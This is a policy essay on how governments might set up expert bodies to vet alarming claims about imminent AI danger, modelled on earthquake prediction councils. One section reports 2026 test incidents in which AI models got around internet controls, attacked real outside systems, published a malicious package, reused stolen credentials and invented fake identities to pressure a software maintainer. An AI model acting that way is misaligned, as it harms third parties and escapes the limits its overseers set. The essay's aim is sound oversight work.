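# Designing official bodies to vet alarming claims about imminent AI danger

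## Why governments need a way to judge claims of imminent AI danger

Governments have long asked panels of scientists to judge whether warnings of disaster are credible. Around 1980, the United States set up a national council to evaluate earthquake predictions, and authorities near active volcanoes convene scientists when one shows signs of unrest. Governments now receive similar warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). An *alarm claim* is a statement that a specific AI system or development will, or may, cause serious harm within a short time, stated or implied. A *vetting body* is an official group of experts that judges whether a claim of imminent danger is credible and reports to the people who can act.

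An official who receives a claim of imminent AI danger has to decide quickly how to respond and can rarely check the claim alone. Most of the evidence sits on a company's servers, and the people able to interpret it tend to work for that company or a competitor. The person raising the alarm may be right, mistaken or seeking attention. Waiting until the matter is clear is risky, because real harm may come first.

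Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, ran into the problem in late 2026 when he asked for the full text of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the right to redact non-public information, and it had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined Byrne's request in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter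 with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Getting the report would solve only part of Byrne's problem. METR's researchers saw the redacted evidence, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, leaving both them and Anthropic's own staff with significant uncertainty. A government with the legal power to demand documents would still need someone to interpret them in time.

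### Four ways the decision can turn out

| | A serious harm follows | No serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials warn or take protective measures** | Justified warning | False alarm |
| **Officials do neither, or reassure the public** | Miss | Justified calm |

A false alarm might take a useful model off the market or stop research for weeks, and people may be slower to heed the next warning. Missing a real danger lets the harm happen, and officials also lose trust if they had told everyone not to worry. Officials who act on weaker evidence will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. To reduce both errors at once, they have to get better at telling true claims from false ones, which is the basic argument for having a vetting body.

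The table can misclassify successful warnings. If officials act on a true claim and prevent the harm, the case falls in the false-alarm cell, and critics will say that nothing was ever going to happen. Earthquake scientists don't face this problem, because a warning can't stop an earthquake, but it could be common with AI.

### The break-ins of 2026

For years, officials could treat most alarming claims about AI as speculation. That became harder in the summer of 2026, when several organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real outside computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability.

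OpenAI came first, on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". One of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much it mattered.

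The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In each, Anthropic had set the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither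 had noticed anything.

In August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company's Muse Spark model had also exploited a security vulnerability in another company, according to the CNN report *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing firm that had also built Anthropic's exercises. Irregular said the incident involved the same fault in the test environment, and that the model had neither escaped a sealed system nor carried out a sophisticated attack.

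The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had switched on the internet connection deliberately to see what the models could do, so this incident, unlike the previous one, did not involve a misconfigured connection.

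The intrusions and attempts are well established, because the organisations responsible have admitted them, usually with dates and counts. It is much less clear how to interpret the models' behaviour, and the clearest evidence of this is that Anthropic changed its mind. In July the company judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It said Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic published a second account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and withdrew that reading. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible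 harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now described "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

An official who relied on the company would have heard in August that a test was badly configured, and by the end of September that the model had a fault, although the facts of the three original intrusions had not changed. The second account was also partly reassuring. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task, and thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Even direct access can leave important questions unanswered. AISI ran its own tests and held its own logs, but still could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

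Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the developers' products. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since a company can profit from a frightening reputation, but it fits these cases badly. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and AISI has no model to sell.

In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked the UK's AI minister how the government had assessed the Hugging Face incident and what developers were required to report. The European Union has a scientific panel that can send formal warnings about AI models. But METR's review of the Anthropic incidents, under an agreement that gives it wide access, was initially set to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend.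 Eight weeks is reasonable for an investigation but far too long for judging a claim that something dangerous will happen next week.

### What an alarm claim can be about

The break-ins led to claims of a *present incident*, meaning that a system has done something harmful or is doing it now. Such claims are the easiest to check because computers keep logs. The urgent questions are whether the activity has stopped and who else it has affected.

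Other claims concern a *dangerous capability in a particular model*, which may not have caused any harm yet. The evidence comes from experiments, and careful conclusions tend to be hedged. METR (2026), in its summary of pre-release tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, called the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks whose results can be verified. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. METR made those observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after Anthropic had reviewed and edited the text. That delay hardly matters for a routine evaluation, but it might take up all the time available to respond to a claim of imminent danger.

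The hardest claim to judge is a *forecast of rapid change*, in which the danger lies in where a trend is heading. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. These findings about the recent past become an alarming claim when someone extrapolates from them that AI will soon be improving itself faster than people can follow. No log or experiment can confirm that extrapolation. Experts can also agree about the present danger but disagree about the warning signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those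 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

One event can lead to more than one kind of claim. After the PyPI case, Anthropic built a simulation of a similar situation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The claim was now about what particular models tend to do, which needs different evidence from a report of a single incident. Anthropic was unsure how far the simulation results carry over to the real world.

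### Predictions, forecasts and base rates

Earthquake scientists distinguish predictions from forecasts, though most people use the words interchangeably. A *prediction* states that an event of a given size will happen in a given place and period, precisely enough to be proved wrong. A *forecast* gives a probability that an event will happen in a given place and period. "This model will take down a national payment system before the end of March" is a prediction. Saying there is a 5% chance of this is a forecast, and the system staying up through March would not refute it. "AI is about to become catastrophic" is neither until the speaker says what would happen, where and by when.

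Judging either one starts from the *base rate*, which is how often an event happens in general. Suppose that one alarm claim in fifty is true, and that a vetting body's first check passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 20 are true and 18 of those pass; 980 are false and 98 of those pass. A claim that passes the check is therefore true only about 16% of the time (18 out of 116). The figures are invented, but when true claims are rare, even a check that seldom errs can pass more false claims than true ones. A 16% chance may still be enough to justify a modest precaution.

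Any attempt to set a base rate for AI would be disputed. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. The two counts measure different things. AISI included failed attempts, deliberately gave agents internet access and gave some of them a task that looked impossible because of its own faulty instructions. Officials could accurately quote the first figure to play down the danger or the second to play it up.

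### Earthquake councils and volcano committees

The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) advises the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency responsible for earthquake science and warnings. USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)* dates the council to 1980 and gives its purpose as supporting the agency's director in the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Blanpied and Arrowsmith (2026), in *NEPEC*, count 48 years since it first formed, which would put its founding nearer 1978. The USGS re-established it in 2006. It can meet to give rapid advice during a series of earthquakes, or to assess a particular prediction that the USGS brings to it. Blanpied and Arrowsmith report that the council, formerly an independent advisory committee, recently became a standing subcommittee of the Scientific Earthquake Studies Advisory Committee.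 It still advises the USGS earthquake programme, and its chair, Ramon Arrowsmith, also sits on the parent committee.

California has its own council, CEPEC. According to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, it advises the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that would have to act on a warning. It meets when the State Geologist requests it or the head of that office directs it to. Its work includes reviewing scientifically prepared predictions for California and judging whether an earthquake or volcanic event may precede a larger one. An earthquake in Los Angeles therefore falls within the remit of two councils that advise different agencies. The councils have met jointly, but as late as 2019 the USGS was asking NEPEC to comment on their respective roles. Any country that sets up AI bodies at more than one level of government should expect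 the same question about their roles.

Volcanic threats are handled differently, with monitoring separated from judgment. A volcano observatory is a permanent institution that records small earthquakes, swelling of the ground and escaping gas at one or more volcanoes, so that its scientists know what normal looks like before anything changes. When the readings depart from normal, a crisis committee of experts meets to interpret them, consider how the unrest might develop and advise the civil authorities, who decide whether to close off land or move people out. In some places the observatory's staff do both jobs.

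Applying any of this to AI means arguing from an imperfect analogy, if only because AI companies own the systems being monitored and can redact the data. The observatory is still a useful comparison for the events of summer 2026. AISI's agents were active on the live internet from 25 to 28 July before a general security alert about unusual traffic revealed them. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, and has since begun to introduce it.

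## Which claims the body takes up and how fast it meets

Before a vetting body can judge an alarming claim, someone has to submit it and someone has to decide that it is worth a meeting. The earthquake councils have written rules for both steps. Several governments now require companies to report AI incidents, but those rules mostly cover harm that has already happened.

### Who may bring a claim

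Outsiders cannot easily get a claim onto CEPEC's agenda. Under the by-laws in CEPEC's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation* (2025), the request form has a space for a council member or an agency, and the chair must receive it at least 14 working days before a regular meeting. Any request for action needs supporting documents. Members of the public can raise urgent matters in an open period at each meeting, but CEPEC (2026) asks them to keep to three minutes, which is too short to make a case for a danger.

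The by-laws protect anyone who is allowed to present a prediction. The presenter becomes an ad hoc member of the council until it has evaluated the prediction, and has immunity for anything they tell the council on the record. An AI body would need something similar, because the people with the best evidence may be employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. Whether such immunity would override those agreements is a separate legal question.

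NEPEC considers the predictions that the USGS brings to it, so an outsider has to persuade the agency first. Some filter is necessary. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction* calls prediction a popular pastime for psychics and pseudo-scientists, and a council that answered all of them would have little time for other work. But scientific merit can't be the only test, because a weak claim may still need an official answer if enough people believe it, as happened with the consultant Iben Browning's prediction of a Missouri earthquake in 1990.

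### What a claim has to contain

The minimum requirements for an earthquake prediction have been settled since 1976. According to the National Academies' *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?*, a prediction must specify a range of magnitudes, an area and a time interval, precisely enough that people can readily judge afterwards whether it succeeded. The report also recommends that scientists state their level of confidence, and that even low-confidence predictions be evaluated. NEPEC's later recommendations on evaluating predictions (2016) cover how to pose a prediction and how to test a prediction method.

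A prediction can give a size, a place and a period and still be almost certain to come true. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days, when such earthquakes happen about every three days in the contiguous states. The network therefore wants predictions to state how probable the event is and why the scientist expects it. If the claim rests on a method that raises alarms repeatedly, Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, also requires a record of every previous alarm and a list of the earthquakes that the method failed to predict. Without that record, a claimant could show a council only the successes.

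Most public warnings about AI would fail these requirements. An invented but typical example is "The next generation of AI models will be able to cripple a country's infrastructure, and it is coming soon." The table shows what a claimant would have to supply before a vetting body could judge this warning.

| Blank | A possible entry | Can the claimant fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | A named model, used as an agent with internet access | Yes, if the model exists. An outsider may know only the company. |
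| **Harm** | A cut in electricity, water or card payments affecting at least 100,000 people for six hours | Yes, although the thresholds are a matter of choice. |
| **Place** | One named country | Sometimes. An agent can attack systems anywhere, and "anywhere" makes the claim easier to fulfil. |
| **Period** | Within 90 days of the model's release | Only roughly. The release date is the company's choice and may change. |
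| **Probability** | 2% | The claimant can write a number but has no record of similar cases from which to derive it. |
| **Evidence** | Logs of tests in which the model took over a replica of a power company's network | Often not. The company may hold the logs. |
| **What would refute it** | The model repeatedly fails the same test when given good tools and enough time | In part. Failure would undermine the claim about ability, but 90 quiet days would barely affect a 2% forecast. |

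Filling in the blanks separates two claims that the original sentence combined. The first is that the model can take over a certain kind of network, which testers could check within days if they had access. The second is that someone or something will use that ability to cause a blackout by a certain date, which depends on attackers, defenders and luck. A body could reach a firm view on the first claim while remaining very unsure about the second.

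A forecast of rapid change may not be able to name the dangerous system, because it doesn't exist yet. Rejecting every such claim would be a mistake. The National Academies described a category that Japan used for similar cases, the "area of intensive study". It covered unexplained anomalies that clearly justified faster investigation but could not support even a low-confidence prediction. The label also served to avoid undue public alarm. An AI body could use the same category for a claim that is worrying but too incomplete to judge, and record what evidence would complete it.

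The body should not require someone reporting an emergency to fill in the blanks before it takes up the report. An engineer who sees an AI agent breaking into a hospital network can't be expected to supply a probability. It would be better for the body's staff to accept the report however it arrives and complete the form themselves.

### Who calls the meeting

Cal OES lists four reasons for convening CEPEC: a possible precursor to a larger event, a scientifically prepared prediction, new research on long-term seismic potential, and any other issue the State Geologist considers important for reducing seismic or volcanic risk. The last reason allows CEPEC to take up cases that nobody foresaw.

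In practice, earthquakes have prompted far more official action than predictions have. California adopted two response plans in 1990. The state wrote one expecting CEPEC to validate short-term predictions, and has never activated it. The other, the California Earthquake Advisory Plan, covers earthquakes that might be precursors to a damaging one, and the state has used it many times. James Goltz, a former executive secretary of the council, described the plans' history in a presentation that Cal OES published in March 2026.

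As a rule of thumb, California's earthquake advisory plan calls for a rapid assessment after an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more on a fault known to have produced large earthquakes. The plan is based on statistics, and *The California Earthquake Advisory Plan* (Roeloffs and Goltz, 2017) cites studies showing that about 5% of moderate earthquakes in California are followed by a larger one within five days and ten kilometres.

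An AI body could adopt triggers of the same kind, such as an agent acting on an outside computer system without permission or a model copying itself to a machine its developer doesn't control. Nobody has counted how often something worse follows such events, so the thresholds would start as guesses and need revising as cases accumulated.

A fixed threshold can also miss slow build-ups. NEPEC's *Letter Report to the USGS Earthquake Hazards Program* (2017) cited L'Aquila, Italy, where a swarm of small earthquakes preceded a damaging one in 2009, but none of the small ones was large enough to trigger a forecast. NEPEC wanted the USGS to calculate and publish probabilities continuously, so that users could decide for themselves when to act. That requires continuous data, and for AI most of it belongs to the companies. Until governments have access to it, a body will depend on triggers and on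 people who raise the alarm.

### How quickly the councils meet

CEPEC convened 17 times from 1986 through 2016 to evaluate recent or ongoing seismic activity. Over roughly the same period, Roeloffs and Goltz count ten earthquake advisories issued by the state, four between 1985 and 1989 and six after the state adopted the 1990 plan. The council therefore seems to have met fairly often without an advisory following, as one would expect of a body that is called early.

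CEPEC holds regular, special and emergency meetings. The chair calls regular meetings when the chair thinks they are necessary, and can call a special meeting on a single subject with one day's notice to members. In an emergency, the chair or the state's warning centre contacts members by telephone or pager, and the usual requirement to notify the public does not apply. A small rapid assessment subcommittee can first judge whether the situation needs a full assessment. Members can confer within several hours of a major earthquake.

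The emergency call follows a set agenda. The council declares the call an official meeting and decides whether anyone else should join. The State Geologist, who chairs the council, describes the event, the area's seismic history and the possible implications, with help from members or outside experts. The council then agrees on a description of the situation and proposes a recommendation, and the chair confirms it by email. If the council can't meet formally, the chair may advise the head of Cal OES directly.

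An earthquake swarm in 2016 shows how the procedure works. On the morning of 26 September, a magnitude 4.3 earthquake struck near Bombay Beach, close to the southern end of the San Andreas fault, and two more above magnitude 4 followed that evening. None reached the rule-of-thumb threshold of magnitude 5, but Cal OES was worried about the location and asked for a call. According to CEPEC's *Background of the September 2016 Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm*, the council conferred at 08:30 the next day. It estimated a 0.03% to 1% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within a week.

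That was quick, but the danger after a possible foreshock falls faster than most people would guess. Seismologists commonly model the rate of further earthquakes as roughly proportional to 1/(*t* + *c*), where *t* is the time since the first shock and *c* is a small constant. If *c* is 0.05 days, a little over an hour, then about 39% of the risk over the next five days falls in the first six hours, and about 66% in the first 24. By the time a council meets the following morning, most of the danger may have passed.

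People have complained for decades that earthquake advisories come too late. In June 1988, California issued a five-day advisory the day after an earthquake south of San Jose. The seismologist Kate Hutton objected that the period of greatest danger had already passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Asking for Locations in Temblor Forecasts*. Goltz made a similar point to CEPEC in March 2026, saying that the probability often drops before the council meets. In 2016 the later steps were slower still. Cal OES issued a notice with the wrong magnitude and didn't correct it until 30 September, when nearly all the risk had passed.

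NEPEC also had to hurry in September 2020, when another swarm near the end of the San Andreas fault left the USGS urgently needing advice on which published models to use for forecasting. The year before, USGS's *Public Meeting (via Teleconference) of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (2019) had given the public about a month's notice of a routine call. This time the agency used an exemption from the federal law that requires advance notice. The USGS record gives both 11 and 30 September as the date of the 2020 call, so it is unclear how fast the council met. The case does show that an openness rule needs an emergency exemption in place beforehand.

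AI dangers won't follow the aftershock curve, so an AI body would need to decide how fast to meet based on the type of claim. A break-in in progress calls for a conversation within hours. If the claim is that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, the deadline is the planned release date, unless the company is already using the model internally. The body may have weeks to consider a forecast of rapid change, but it should ask early whether any decision has to be made sooner.

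### A standing council or one assembled for the occasion

Governments could save money by gathering experts only when an alarm comes, but the experts would then take longer to report. In January 2011, NEPEC set up an independent panel of eight to assess the earthquake hazard around New Madrid, Missouri. The panel held several calls and a two-day meeting with outside experts, and reported to the council on 16 April, according to the USGS record. Three months was reasonable for a question about long-term hazard. A panel facing an emergency would surely move faster, but it would still have to find members, check them for conflicts of interest and settle its legal position before starting work.

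NEPEC weighed the choice in 2017, when it considered a proposal for a regional council for Cascadia, the earthquake zone off the Pacific Northwest coast. Making the council a standing subcommittee of NEPEC would give it a clear line to the USGS, access to experienced colleagues and legal immunity for its members. It would also ensure that the members met occasionally even if nothing urgent arose. But it would add to the USGS's administrative burden and could delay the council's messages, which would have to go through NEPEC to reach the agency's management. NEPEC supported creating the council but left its structure open.

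Those uneventful meetings are a large part of the case for a standing body. Morgan Page, a USGS scientist on the California council, told CEPEC in March 2026 that members could use them to prepare message templates and choose forecasting models, so they wouldn't have to make those decisions in a crisis. The meetings also help when members leave. Of the eight people on the council during the 2016 swarm, only Page and Greg Beroza remained a decade later.

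But a council can exist and still be unready. At the same meeting, the members skipped their scheduled review of emergency procedures. Goltz later told them that CEPEC should meet regularly, which it has not always done, and that its 1990 advisory plan was out of date. He added that, because of staff turnover, someone should periodically brief the Cal OES leadership on the council's purpose. NEPEC was even less ready. The USGS record lists no meeting after September 2021, and in March 2026 its representative said that the council had been reconstituted but had not yet met.

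On balance, the standing body still looks better for AI, provided it practises. A small core could meet every few months and keep a list of specialists to call in for particular claims, with their conflicts of interest and security clearances already checked. CEPEC's by-laws already let the chair and the head of Cal OES appoint ad hoc members with expertise the council lacks.

### How AI alarms reach a government

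California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. After an earthquake near the San Andreas fault, the office can have a panel of seismologists on the telephone by the next morning, but SB 53 created no equivalent panel to interpret reports about AI.

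The statute also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The companies mentioned no injuries in their accounts of the 2026 break-ins, so it is doubtful that most of the break-ins would have qualified. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. Those summaries may reveal a danger before it causes harm, but a quarterly schedule is too slow for urgent warnings.

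New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies that sign it two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The EU's scientific panel can also warn the AI Office about danger still to come by sending it a "qualified alert".

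Even the longest of these deadlines is much shorter than the delay in Australia in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the effects had been serious, officials would have lost about three months in which to contain them.

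A legal deadline might not have closed that gap. Reporting periods generally start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to recognise what their models had done. The report also has to reach the right government. A developer could satisfy California's rule by telling Cal OES, without notifying the government of the country whose systems its agent had entered.

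A vetting body should take reports from victims, security firms and other governments as well as from developers. In the Hugging Face case, a body that waited for the developer's public account would have started work five days after the victim's announcement.

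## How a claim is tested

Once a claim is precise enough to judge, a vetting body has to decide how far to believe it. Earthquake councils have looked mainly at whether a known physical process could produce the event, whether the claimant's method has done better than chance on past cases, and how much the new evidence raises the probability above the base rate. A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. The best-known prediction that NEPEC endorsed had a plausible mechanism but was based on only six past earthquakes, and the next one came more than a decade later than predicted.

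### Past performance

A method that raises enough alarms will sometimes be right, so a few successes are weak evidence that it works. *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) describes a common way to check for luck. Researchers keep the predictions fixed, shuffle the earthquake dates many times, and count how often the predictions do as well on the shuffled dates as on the real ones. If that almost never happens, they tend to conclude that the method works.

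Luen and Stark showed how easily a trivial method can pass a test against shuffled earthquake dates. Their rule, which needs no instruments or theory, is that any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, anywhere in the world, will be followed by another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. On a global catalogue for 2000 to 2004, the rule correctly predicted only about 5% of earthquakes, but it did that well less than once in 1,000 tries when the dates were shuffled. The rule passes because earthquakes cluster in time, and shuffling the dates breaks up the clusters.

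They recommend leaving the earthquakes as they happened and testing whether the method does better than a simple rule like this one. Weather forecasters face the same standard. Predicting rain tomorrow whenever it rains today works fairly well, so a forecaster who can't do better adds little.

The comparison also has to allow for how much time and territory the alarms cover, since a permanent alarm for the whole planet would correctly predict every earthquake. Shi, Liu and Zhang, whose work Luen and Stark review, allowed for this when they scored China's official predictions for 1990 to 1998. They divided the region into 3,743 cells. For each set of predictions, they took the share of cells with earthquakes where forecasters had predicted one, and subtracted the share of cells without earthquakes where forecasters had predicted one. Predicting an earthquake in every cell therefore scores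 1 − 1 = 0.

AI models have been getting better at hacking for years, so anyone who keeps predicting that the next ones will be better can build an excellent record without special insight. A vetting body should check whether the claimant's past warnings were more accurate than predictions made by extending the existing trend.

### Three predictions the councils reviewed

In January 1981, NEPEC held a hearing on a prediction by Brian Brady of the US Bureau of Mines and William Spence of the USGS. Brady and Spence expected a series of great earthquakes off the coast of central Peru, near Lima, between late June and September, with the largest above magnitude 9. Brady had studied how rock fractures in laboratories and mines, and argued that the same process operates at the scale of a whole fault.

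The council found nothing in the theory as presented, or in the record of earthquakes off Peru, to support the predicted times, places and sizes. Brady had a mechanism, but the council could not see how such exact dates followed from it. The council advised Peru's government not to take the prediction seriously, and its members said they would have no serious reservations about being in Lima on the predicted dates. The first date passed without the earthquake, Brady withdrew the prediction in July, and no great earthquake struck Lima that year.

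The case for predicting an earthquake at Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in central California, was much stronger. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The proposed mechanism was that plate movement loads the fault at a steady rate, and the same stretch breaks each time the stress reaches its limit. William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the USGS calculated that the next earthquake was due around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come by early 1993. NEPEC endorsed the prediction, and the USGS announced it in April 1985 and filled the area with instruments. The earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004, though it was roughly the expected size and broke roughly the expected stretch of fault.

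Anyone can redo the basic arithmetic. The gaps between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, which average just under 22, and 22 years after 1966 is 1988. But the gaps have a standard deviation of about seven years, so on a bell curve the chance of an earthquake within five years of 1988 is only about 50%. Bakun and Lindh got a narrower window by treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception that came early. With so few cases, setting one aside made a large difference to the stated confidence. A council could look for such adjustments in any claim.

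In early 2004, a group led by the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok predicted that an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more would strike the deserts of southern California by 5 September. The USGS had not yet re-established NEPEC, so CEPEC reviewed the prediction. The group's method searched for chains of small earthquakes that lengthen in the months before a large one, and it had two apparent successes in 2003, one in Japan and one in central California. CEPEC treated the work as legitimate research but advised the state in March that the results did not justify special action, because nobody had established the method's physical basis and the prediction covered a very large area, more than 30,000 square kilometres. No such earthquake occurred there by the deadline.

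The councils were therefore right to reject the Peru and southern California predictions, and NEPEC was wrong about the timing of the Parkfield prediction it endorsed. This record is weak evidence of skill, because large earthquakes rarely strike a given region in a given few months. Someone who rejected every prediction unread would have been right about Peru, southern California and Parkfield's deadline, but would also have rejected any prediction that was going to come true. The councils' reasoning is better evidence, because they identified specific weaknesses before anyone knew the outcome.

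NEPEC's mistake over Parkfield did little harm. Many of the instruments were still running when the earthquake came in 2004, and they recorded it in great detail. The data showed no clear warning sign in the days before it. An AI body could respond similarly to a plausible but unproven claim, by arranging closer monitoring before recommending anything more disruptive.

### How far new evidence moves the odds

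Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A probability of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if it isn't. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it looks. In the earlier invented example of a first check on alarm claims, the starting odds that a claim is true are 1 to 49, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the starting odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49, which is the same 16% probability as before.

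The claim that the September 2016 swarm of small earthquakes near Bombay Beach might lead to a major one had a believable mechanism. The swarm occurred on a network of cross-faults that, according to a USGS statement reproduced by Earthjay (2016), connects the southern end of the San Andreas fault with another fault further south. CEPEC's *The Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm of September 2016* (2016) says that stress from the swarm might set off an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more on the San Andreas, where that stretch had not had a major earthquake for over 300 years.

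The Watchers (2016), a news site that covers natural hazards, reported the USGS figures. In an average week, the chance of such an earthquake on the southern San Andreas was 1 in 6,000. On 27 September, with the swarm under way, the chance over the following week was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100. By 30 September the USGS had lowered its range to between 0.006% and 0.2%, as Pasadena Now reported. The update also gave the normal chance as about 0.006%, just over a third of the earlier 1 in 6,000. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from these probabilities.

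| Estimate for the following week | Odds | Implied ratio if the normal chance is 1 in 6,000 | Implied ratio if the normal chance is 0.006% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **27 September, low** (1 in 3,000) | 1 to 2,999 | 2 | 6 |
| **27 September, high** (1 in 100) | 1 to 99 | 61 | 168 |
| **30 September, low** (0.006%) | 1 to 16,666 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **30 September, high** (0.2%) | 1 to 499 | 12 | 33 |

The seismologists calculated their estimates differently. CEPEC took its range from several models of how earthquakes trigger one another. But any probability implies a ratio, and a council can ask whether that ratio is believable. The second row implies that such a swarm is 61 times as likely in a week leading up to a great earthquake as in any other week. If that is true, a great earthquake is about sixty times more likely than usual after such a swarm, but there is still a 99% chance that none follows.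 Officials need to hear both figures before they decide whether a 1% risk is worth acting on.

The table also shows how much the result depends on the base rate. A ratio of 0.4 would mean that the swarm had made a great earthquake less likely than in a normal week, which makes little sense here. More likely, the two figures for the normal chance came from different calculations. If a council multiplies a base rate by a likelihood ratio, an error of this size in the base rate will carry through to its answer, at least while the probabilities are small.

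Both ends of the range fell about fivefold between the two dates, as the models took account of the absence of a larger earthquake. Stein and Jacobson (2016), in *California Issues One-week Earthquake Advisory for San Andreas Fault*, noted afterwards that the advisory had ended "without further rumbling". That outcome could not show which end of the range was closer to the truth, because a quiet week was by far the most likely result at either end.

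The high estimate was more than thirty times the low one, mainly because of a disagreement about how earthquakes work. CEPEC put the chance of another earthquake above magnitude 4.3 at about 30%. Earthquakes generally become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude (the Gutenberg–Richter law). Magnitude 7 is 2.7 points above 4.3, so earthquakes of that size should be about 500 times rarer. Dividing 30% by 500 gives 0.06%, near the bottom of CEPEC's range. To get close to 1%, a modeller has to assume that a small earthquake beside a major fault is unusually likely to grow into a large one.

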